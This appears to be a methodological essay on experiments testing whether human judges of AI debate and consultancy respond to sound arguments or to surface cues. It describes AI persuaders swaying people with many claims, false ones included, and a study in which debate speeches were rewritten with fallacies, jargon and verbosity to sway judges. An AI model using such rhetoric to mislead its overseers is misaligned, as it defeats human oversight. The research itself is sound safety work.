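A judge who scores 55% unaided will agree on 52.5% of questions with an adviser who scores 75%, and on 50% with an adviser who flips coins. She would need a very long experiment to tell the two apart by how often they agree with her. She can do better by giving most weight to agreement on the questions where she feels sure, provided that she is more accurate when she is more confident. But if she is confident in a mistaken belief, she will learn to trust advisers who share it.

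### Twenty minutes of checking

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards right and wrong advice. They recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on the same four subjects as the preliminary experiment. For each question, participants first gave a probability for both options. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second probability. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer to each question.

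The lists did not improve accuracy. Participants who received them got 73% right and the others got 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. Participants with lists did significantly worse than the others in the first of two waves of recruitment, but not in the second. Specialists reviewed the lists for the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

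Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they first saw it and rose again after they had done their research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Among participants without lists, the difference $D$ was 0.72, which means their odds grew by about twice as large a factor when the model was right. The lists seem to have made participants slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants with lists moved as far towards wrong answers as those without, but less far towards right ones, which reduced $D$ to about 0.50. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

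The published estimates also imply roughly how far participants moved towards the model's answers. Participants without lists raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.17 on average. Given that the model was right three times out of four, this implies that they moved about 2.0 towards its right answers and about 1.3 towards its wrong ones. Trusting an adviser known to be right 75% of the time would have moved them 1.10 in both cases. After 20 minutes of checking, participants were somewhat more persuaded by the model's mistakes than if they had done no research and relied only on its accuracy rate.

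The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An individual can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer, but a group that weighs its evidence properly should become less confident in wrong answers, on average, as it investigates them. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of the model's answer, and her research has a one in five chance of exposing an error if the answer is wrong. Her confidence should rise to 79% if she finds nothing wrong and fall to zero if she finds an error. Averaged over many wrong answers, it should therefore fall to about 63%.

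Recchia and colleagues' participants did the opposite, which supports the diagnosis of bias and fits what several participants wrote about their research. Bias may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 gave only twelve wrong answers, and online sources may have been unusually misleading on those questions. Participants may also have trusted the model too little when they first saw its answer and corrected this later. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a related earlier finding that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can become less critical of its reasoning.

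### Judges who start with opposing beliefs

Judges who hold strong views may be harder to persuade through debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and their co-authors screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources, and judges could question it over three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each.

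| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper reports a benefit from debate of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, measured as the gap between final scores in debate and consultancy. Only the first gap is statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, and the gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The test of whether the effect of the format depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so there is little basis for saying that debate works better on people with mainstream beliefs. The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start,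 which suggests that general scepticism about COVID-19 policy was a poor guide to how someone would judge these claims.

Counting switches shows that debate helped mostly by protecting judges who were already right. Among mainstream judges, about 15% of sessions in either format ended in a switch towards the truth, but switches away from the truth occurred in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges followed a similar but weaker pattern. Debate may have protected judges because the honest debater was there to defend the correct answer. *Does More Advice Help?* describes a similar idea in research on advice, that conflicting advisers may stop a judge from trusting any one of them blindly.

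The consultancy results can be split by whether the consultant was right, which makes it possible to look for discrimination:

| | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a consultant who disagreed and was right | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Switched to a consultant who disagreed and was wrong | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Abandoned an answer that the consultant defended, when it was right | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
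| Abandoned an answer that the consultant defended, when it was wrong | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Judges switched to the consultant's side in roughly 60% of the sessions where it disagreed with them, although the paper describes disagreement as often triggering resistance. They switched about half the time when the consultant was wrong, and 24 percentage points more often when it was right. Sceptical judges were better than mainstream ones at telling right answers from wrong ones, and more than a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer dropped it while a consultant was arguing for it. They may have noticed how weak the case was. Some of these reversals will be noise, though, since judges also abandoned about a tenth of the right answers that a consultant was defending. That rate is higher than the results from the ten students in the pilot for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* would suggest.

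The 24-point difference may partly reflect what judges already knew about the subject. When a consultant and a judge disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, so wrong consultants always face judges who started with the right answer. Those judges may hold their answers more firmly because they know something about the subject. They would then resist wrong consultants more than ignorant judges resist right ones, even if nobody followed the argument. Comparing judges with equal initial confidence would reduce this problem, but confidence is an imperfect measure of knowledge.

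Debate also improved calibration, the match between how sure judges were and how often they were right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence as a proportion and $o$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. The debate score was only a little better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering "50%" every time. Because 70% of debate verdicts were correct, answering "70%" every time would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the judges' own ratings.

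However, the judges may not have meant their ratings as probabilities. With two options, a judge with no idea which is right should say 50%, and no judge should be less than 50% sure of the answer she prefers. Yet the study has a category of judges whose initial confidence in their chosen answer was 40 or below. They presumably meant something like "not very confident", and the Brier score penalises them for it.

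### A gain that starts below 50%

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied beliefs that people hold less strongly. Their questions concerned ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as "supersonic aircraft exist" and "supersonic aircraft do not exist". They then chose between two specific statements on the topic and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person judged only one question, so one debate could not affect their judgment of another.

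Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who questioned a consultant. The gain from debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). To test transfer, other participants answered a related question after the debate. Model judges improved much less consistently than people did.

The percentages come from fairly small groups. Of the 92 judges in the debate condition, 38 were right at first. Nineteen others then switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, which left 53 right. If all 92 had guessed at the end, about 46 would have been right on average, and the number would have differed from 46 by at least 7 about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. These judges clearly improved on their initial accuracy, but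 it is not clear that they ended up more accurate than guessing. It is also not clear that they did better than the consultancy group, since chance could easily produce a 9-point difference between the final scores of groups this small.

The low starting point matters too, because random switching raises the accuracy of any group that starts below 50%. If a proportion $p$ of judges start out right, and a proportion $s$ of all judges switch for reasons unrelated to the truth, the expected final accuracy is

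$$p + s(1 - 2p).$$

In this case $p$ was 0.413 and a quarter of the judges switched, so random switching would have raised accuracy to 45.7%, or from 38 right answers to 42, which accounts for about 4 of the 15 extra right answers. The significance test used by Carro and colleagues does not allow for this, because it compares the 19 switches towards the truth and 4 away with an even split. Since 54 judges were initially wrong and only 38 were right, random switching would on average produce more switches towards the truth than away from it.

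The remaining gain is unlikely to be due to chance. About 35% of the judges who were initially wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who were initially right. If 23 of the 92 judges had switched at random, the probability that four or fewer of them came from the initially right group would be less than 1%. Something connected with the truth influenced who switched. In consultancy, by contrast, 16 of the 80 judges switched towards the truth and 18 away from it, which is about what random switching would produce.

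That influence may not have come from the quality of the arguments. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with one of the general statements, so that the two would not drift towards the same position. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the dishonest debater had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, while its opponent mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle the matter at once. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so it cannot show how many people would have corrected themselves on a second look.

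Debate seems to have helped judges more when they began with the false general belief. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of judges who began with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant by itself. The first group was still wrong more often than not after the debate, so a debate can correct many people's beliefs and leave most of the group mistaken.

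Judges' confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68), although only debate improved their accuracy. This fits older research on advice, summarised in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), which found that people become more confident in their final decision after receiving advice, whether or not they follow it. Increased confidence is therefore weak evidence that an argument persuaded a judge, because judges may become more confident just by spending more time on the question.

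Differences in confidence between judges were more informative. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate in this condition with others who had read one before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those given with at least 85. The last group made up just over a quarter of all verdicts. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts. However, the most confident verdicts were correct less often than their ratings implied, and such confidence could come as easily from already knowing the subject as from following the debate.

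### Paying for accurate probabilities

A judge who loses nothing by being wrong may click carelessly, exaggerate her certainty or give the answer she thinks the researchers want. Researchers can discourage this by paying her according to a proper scoring rule, the general name for rules that, like Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, reward honest probabilities best. A quadratic rule is easier to turn into money, because the payment cannot fall below zero. If she reports probability $r$ for an answer, she receives $1-(1-r)^2$ pounds if the answer is right and $1-r^2$ if it is wrong. When her true belief is $b$, her expected payment is

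$$b\left[1-(1-r)^2\right] + (1-b)\left[1-r^2\right].$$

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to the report $r$ is $2(b-r)$, which is zero only when $r$ equals the judge's belief $b$. A judge who is 70% sure can expect 79p if she reports 70%, 75p if she reports 50% and 70p if she reports 100%. Moderate exaggeration lowers her expected payment by only a few pence, so she may exaggerate anyway if she enjoys sounding certain. A judge who dislikes risk has an incentive to report something closer to 50%, where the payment is 75p whatever happens.

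A researcher can measure a judge's confidence by offering her a choice between two bets. One pays £1 if her verdict is right, and the other pays £1 with a stated chance, say 60%, from a random draw. If she prefers to bet on her verdict at 60% but takes the draw at 80%, her confidence lies between 60% and 80%. Since the prize is the same either way, her attitude to risk should not affect the choice.

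Payments like these help to identify judges who are guessing, because guessers do best by admitting that they have no idea. The payments cannot distinguish between other ways of reaching a verdict. If one judge is 90% sure because she did the sum, and another is 90% sure because the model has been right nine times out of ten, both should report 90% and accept the same bets. A scoring rule encourages judges to report their confidence honestly, but the payment doesn't depend on their reasons for it.

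These payments also work only where the researchers have an answer key, because they can't settle the bet without one.

### Acting on a belief

Researchers can observe what people do without knowing who is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to somebody, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. It notes that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about its source. An action can therefore suggest a stronger belief than the person holds. If a collapsed bridge would be a hundred times as bad as a detour, an official should close the bridge when she thinks a lorry has more than about a 1% chance of bringing it down. Her decision to close it shows only that her probability is above a threshold set by the stakes, which may be far below 50%.

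*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuasion leads people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus. Some had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 experienced professional fundraisers, and the rest had one about an unrelated subject. They could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated conversation, conversations with the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.3p. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

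A donation is better evidence of commitment than a rating, since the donor gives up money. But it does not show that she believed what the AI told her, as she may have felt generous or wanted to end the conversation politely. This experiment also does not show what would happen in a debate, where an opponent could challenge the AI's facts.

The same team's studies of political attitudes show more directly that strong persuasion does not require good reasons. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation with a persuader. AI systems changed participants' minds more than any group of people did, including elite competitive debaters who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The advantage seems to have come from the number of claims the AI systems made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the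 researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters.

Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with attitude change as accurate ones. Participants who heard a higher proportion of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' attitudes changed a lot, but they discriminated very little between accurate and inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each extra claim persuaded people by its content or whether a long list of claims simply looked impressive, in which case the number of claims was a surface cue. Policy questions have no agreed correct answers,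 so the study could not measure verdict accuracy, but its results suggest that unaided listeners are poor at screening out false evidence.

To check whether the effects lasted, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect.

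An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from inattention or a wish to please the researchers. Its duration may also be evidence of how people formed the belief, because psychologists have found that attitudes adopted without much thought fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effects to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages left little time to think of objections, but the effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. This is some evidence against the idea that participants were simply overwhelmed. It doesn't show that they evaluated the claims, since someone can think hard about a false statistic and remember it for a year.

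Persistence would also be a poor test of good reasons in a debate because a judge who had good reasons may still change their verdict later. The official who has always distrusted the bridge will probably give the same verdict next year, while the one who did the calculation may have forgotten about the girders or learned that they have been repaired.

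## Experiments that change the argument or its presentation

A judge who changes her mind during a debate may be responding to anything in it. To test whether a particular feature matters, researchers can prepare two versions of the debate that differ only in that feature, randomly assign judges to read one or the other, and compare the verdicts. If the groups are large enough, each will contain a similar mix of experts, sceptics and careless readers, so a reliable difference in the verdicts must be due to that feature.

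| What researchers change | What they keep the same | Whose verdicts should change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the argument is sound | Answer, source, length and tone | Judges who evaluate the argument |
| The source named for an answer or argument | Wording | Judges who defer |
| Speaking order | Both sides' speeches | Judges who favour whoever speaks first or last |
| Style, such as length or vocabulary | Evidence and reasoning | Judges who follow that surface cue |
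| Whether judges see any argument | Answer and source | Judges who respond to the argument, or just to the fact that there is one |

Suppose 80% of officials turn the lorry away when page 12 of the bridge report describes a rusted girder, but only 30% do when it describes a rusted handrail. Then the page's content must have decided the verdict for at least 50% of officials. The true share could be higher, because officials who reacted the opposite way would cancel out some of the others. This experiment can't show why 30% turn the lorry away even in the handrail version.

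### Argument strength and source expertise

Psychologists developed these designs to study ordinary persuasion. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds either by a central route, where they think about the arguments, or by a peripheral route, where they respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested whether the route people take depends on how much the issue affects them.

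The experimenters played a recording to 145 students at the University of Missouri, supposedly so that they could rate its broadcast quality. It argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

- **Involvement.** The exam might start next year, when it would affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it would not.
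- **Source.** The recording drew on a report by either a local high-school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

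Every version had the same speaker, eight arguments and about the same length. Afterwards, the students rated the proposed exam. The table gives their average attitudes on a standardised scale, where higher numbers are more favourable and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
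| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

A group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. When the exam might start next year, strong arguments improved attitudes by about 1.1 units on average, and an expert source by only 0.1. When it was ten years away, strong arguments improved them by 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine adverts, using sports celebrities as the peripheral cue.

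This suggests that a judge's willingness to follow an argument depends partly on what is at stake for her. A paid volunteer judging a bridge she will never cross has about as little at stake as a student hearing about an exam ten years away. However, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes "somewhat unstable results" in later studies of whether personal stakes make people assess messages without bias. It proposes that stakes have this effect only when people have few existing ideas about the topic.

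The experiment also shows how hard it is to change one factor without affecting another. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 out of 11 when the source was the commission and 5.7 when it was the school class. But strong arguments raised the same rating from 4.9 to 7.6, so the students evidently judged expertise more by what the speaker said than by the label. A judge who hears a better argument might therefore decide that the speaker is competent and defer to them, which would look like a response to argument quality.

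Varying the number of arguments creates a similar problem. Chaiken (1980) found that highly involved people were swayed more by a long list of arguments than by a likeable speaker. Petty and colleagues pointed out that a listener can notice a list is long without thinking about the arguments on it, so they used eight arguments throughout. Likewise, people in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations may have responded to the number of claims without thinking about the claims themselves.

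### Strength and validity

Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a pool that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from students in an earlier test, and their weak arguments from a pool that had drawn mostly objections. The main result is therefore somewhat circular, since arguments that one group of students liked went on to persuade another group. It shows that the involved students paid attention to the content, because otherwise the difference between the two sets could not have affected them, but it doesn't show that they could tell good arguments from bad ones. In the example about test scores, for instance, the falling scores might have recovered without any exam. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) addresses this by assessing the pair's materials against normative standards as well as empirically.

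Debate researchers can avoid the problem by using questions with known answers and defining quality as validity. They could take a sound mathematical argument, alter one step so the conclusion no longer follows, and keep the length, tone and number of steps the same. A mathematician could confirm which version is valid, whatever readers think of it. The most useful examples would be valid arguments that readers tend to dislike and invalid ones they tend to like, because a judge who only follows what sounds convincing would get these wrong.

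Researchers would also need to vary whether the argument is valid separately from whether the answer is correct. If only correct answers come with valid arguments, a judge who already knows the answer will seem to be assessing the arguments. The judge should also see some correct answers with invalid arguments and some incorrect answers with arguments that are valid but start from a false premise.

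### Reasons with nothing in them

People may also find an argument persuasive simply because someone gave one. The best-known evidence is from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

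| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a small favour when the request includes anything that sounds like a reason. On this view, they consider the reason's content only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

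The result became famous, often in the exaggerated form that the word "because" works whatever follows it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), reexamined the data and found them too noisy to support much of a conclusion. Each cell of the table represents only 15 to 25 people. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, so the content of the reason appears to have mattered. Under the theory, an empty reason should also help more with small favours than with large ones. The estimated difference was 33 percentage points, but the standard error was 19. Another weakness is that the experimenter who ran half of the sessions knew the hypothesis.

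Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), used the same set-up but did not reproduce the result. In one study, fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is the wrong way to measure mindlessness. This seems right, since someone could notice that the reason was empty and still let a stranger copy five pages because the wait is short.

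Verdicts suit the method better because a judge is supposed to say what is true, and politeness is no reason to accept an answer. But the evidence about AI explanations is limited and mixed. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave people nutrition recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones, but the study had only 30 participants across the three groups. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how it had made its predictions.

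### Taking the argument away

To separate the effect of a consultant's argument from the effect of its answer, researchers can include a stance-only control, in which some judges learn which answer the consultant favours but see no argument. Suppose that judges' confidence in the consultant's answer rises by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
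| Answer only | 15 | 15 |
| Answer and argument | 20 | 18 |
| Added by the argument | 5 | 3 |

Without the answer-only group, the argument might seem to have moved judges 20 points towards the truth. In fact, 15 of those points come from learning the consultant's answer. The argument adds 5 points when the consultant is right and 3 when it is wrong, so it contributes only 2 points of discrimination:

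$$(20-15)-(18-15)=2.$$

In this example, the consultant's answer had the same effect whether it was right or wrong, so subtracting 18 from 20 would have given the same result. But judges who know something about the subject will accept right answers more readily even without an argument. If the answer alone had moved them 17 points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong, the argument would have added 3 points in both cases and would not have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

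The argument may add 3 points to judges' confidence in wrong answers because they find a false argument convincing, or because they are reassured that the consultant has an argument to give. To distinguish these explanations, another group of judges could receive the answer with an empty reason. If their confidence rises by 18 points whether the consultant is right or wrong, the presence of a reason accounts for the 3 points. The real argument's content would then have added 2 points when the consultant was right and none when it was wrong.

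If individual changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 4,900 independent judgements in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points. A smaller study could easily show that judges move towards the consultant's answer, but not whether the argument helped them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The control works differently in a debate, where judges already see both answers. Researchers could instead tell some judges which debater is defending the model's own answer, and see whether that debater wins more often with the same speeches. In a full source swap, they would attach this label to one debater for half the judges and to the other debater for the rest, which normally means telling some judges something false. But if two models disagree about the question, researchers can truthfully tell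 half the judges which side one model supports and the other half which side the other model supports.

### Moving a rhetorical device from one side to the other

A style swap follows the same logic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested one with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). On their project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, they ask whether the winner changes when the same "advantage" moves from one side to the other.

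The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had found that person especially suspicious. The judge had not read the story. Each model presented some of the facts, argued for its accusation and then gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence.

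For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In an altered debate, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias and left the other side's speeches alone. They used four types of alteration, applied each to the true side and to the false side, and made two variants of every combination. This gives

$$4 \times (1 + 4 \times 2 \times 2) = 68$$

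debates. Because the true and false sides received the same number of alterations, a judge who simply follows the altered side would be right as often as wrong.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit's accuser.

Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a signed logistic model. Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. Let $Y$ be 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 if she chooses B. Let $X$ be 1 if A's speeches are altered, −1 if B's are, and 0 if neither side's are. The model is

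$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta X,$$

where logit means log-odds. The intercept $\alpha$ describes how often judges choose A in an unaltered debate, and $\beta$ is how far an alteration moves the log-odds towards the side that has it. The estimates were $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$. If $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, judges choose A with probability $\sigma(0.814)$, or 69%, when A's speeches are altered and $\sigma(0.082)$, or 52%, when B's are. The effect of altering one side is half that gap:

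$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right] \approx 8.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002). The full gap of about 17 points suggests that at least 17% of judges would have accused someone else if the same kind of alteration had been on the other side. Most judges could not say afterwards which side had been altered.

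The types of alteration had similar estimated effects:

| Type | What changed in one side's speeches | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Reasoning built around the facts that side had presented first | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding vocabulary | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | More words and one extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

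None of these effects was individually statistically significant. Only about 75 judges saw each type, and it would take roughly 250 to reliably detect an 8.6-point effect for one type. Liu and colleagues therefore have evidence that the alterations as a group swayed judges, but cannot say which ones did. The verbosity result would be ambiguous even in a larger study, because a judge who counts an extra reason in a side's favour may be responding to its content rather than to the added length.

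A judge who follows the reasoning should move away from the side that commits fallacies. The judges moved an estimated 7.1 points towards that side, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0. They may not have rewarded bad reasoning, but they are unlikely to have penalised it by more than about 4 points.

### How far the result extends

The results differed between the two speakers, which the average shift doesn't show. Judges chose A in 70.8% of the unaltered debates, 66.9% of those where A's speeches were altered, and 49.7% of those where B's were altered. Altering B's speeches seems to have helped B by about 21 points, while altering A's had no detectable benefit for A. Under the signed model, an alteration has the same effect on the log-odds whichever side it is on, so the model predicts that judges will choose A in only 61% of unaltered debates. A mismatch at least this large would occur by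 chance about 6% of the time. It could also come from something unusual in the four unaltered debates, since there was only one per story. The comparison between altering A and altering B doesn't depend on those debates, so the evidence for an overall effect still holds.

How the researchers selected the debates is a bigger problem for the size of the effect. They first showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to alterations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or wordiness may well affect people less.

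This screening may also have selected for better arguments. Each attempt produced new speeches, and some will have made their case more clearly by chance. A clearer case is more likely to persuade a model, and also more likely to persuade a person for good reasons. Researchers could check this by rewriting speeches with no instruction about style, screening them in the same way, and measuring how far they shift human verdicts.

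The other side's speeches also stayed the same, so it could not respond to the alteration. If the altered speech contained a false choice between two options, the opponent could not point that out. The experiment therefore shows how judges react to unchallenged rhetoric, which an honest opponent might expose in a live debate. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rhetoric can influence judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond" goes further than this design supports.

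The judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, and accuracy differed little between altered and unaltered debates, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. The low accuracy also suggests that these debates did little to help judges find the culprit. People are probably easier to sway with style when the arguments leave them undecided, so the same alterations might change fewer verdicts on a question where one side had clearly better evidence.

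The experiment also used only four stories. Every story had alterations on both sides, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the main result. But Liu and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling the judges, so it accounts for how much the estimate might vary with other people reading the same debates, but not with other stories, let alone with questions in science or engineering.

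### Speaking order

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The researchers say their balanced design lets them estimate this effect without confounding, but they kept the speaking order fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in the stories about a briefcase and a trophy. The 63% and 41% figures therefore come from different pairs of stories.

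The stories seem to have differed widely in difficulty. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback and 66% for the necklace, compared with 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. If speaking order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it at random, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories both had the true side first. The reported p-value is much smaller because it treats the 369 judges as 369 separate tests of speaking order.

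A little evidence suggests that the first pair of stories was not easier than the second. In the unaltered debates, the six models used for screening gave 5 right verdicts out of 12 on the quarterback and necklace stories, and 8 out of 12 on the other two. But this is a very small sample, and models may not find the same stories difficult as human judges do.

Researchers could settle whether speaking first helps a debater win by running each debate in both orders, with half the judges of every story reading the true side first. If the first speaker still won more often, the difficulty of the stories could not be the reason.

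## Records of how judges read, question and check

Liu and colleagues could tell that their altered speeches swayed judges as a group, but not how any particular judge had read the debate. Process tracing can help researchers find this out. They record what a judge reads, asks, checks or says while deciding, and try to work out from the record how she reached her verdict.

These records are better at ruling out explanations for a verdict than at confirming them. If an official never opened page 12 of the bridge report, she cannot have based her verdict on reading it. But a record that she opened it doesn't show whether she studied the page or just glanced at it and went back to trusting the debater who used engineering terms.

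### What researchers can record

| Method | What researchers record | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Time per turn | How long the judge takes before moving on | She spends that time on the debate |
| Eye tracking | Where she looks, in what order and for how long | She is thinking about what she is looking at |
| Information board | Which covered passages she opens | She opens what she thinks is relevant, and reads it |
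| Mouse movement | The path of her cursor | The path reflects her attention or hesitation |
| Think-aloud | What she says while deciding | She can put her reasons into words, and speaking does not change them |
| Questions to debaters | What she asks, and when | She asks about what she doubts, and uses the reply |
| Checks | Which quotations or sources she looks up | She compares them with the debater's claim |

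Eye tracking can pick up differences that readers are unaware of. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an earlier study whose participants were close to chance at telling AI-written news articles from human ones. Using the participants' gaze and physiological measurements, however, machine-learning models could predict whether a human or an AI had written an article. The paper also describes a study in which readers' eyes rested longer on AI-written text, which suggests that they found it harder to process. A judge's eyes might similarly rest on the invalid step of an argument without her realising that anything is wrong, though they might also rest there because the step contains a long word.

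An information board covers each passage until the judge clicks on it or points at it. It is a substitute for eye tracking that costs less, but covering the text changes how people read. Some judges may not bother to click on a quotation they would otherwise have glanced at, and others may click on every passage just because it is clickable.

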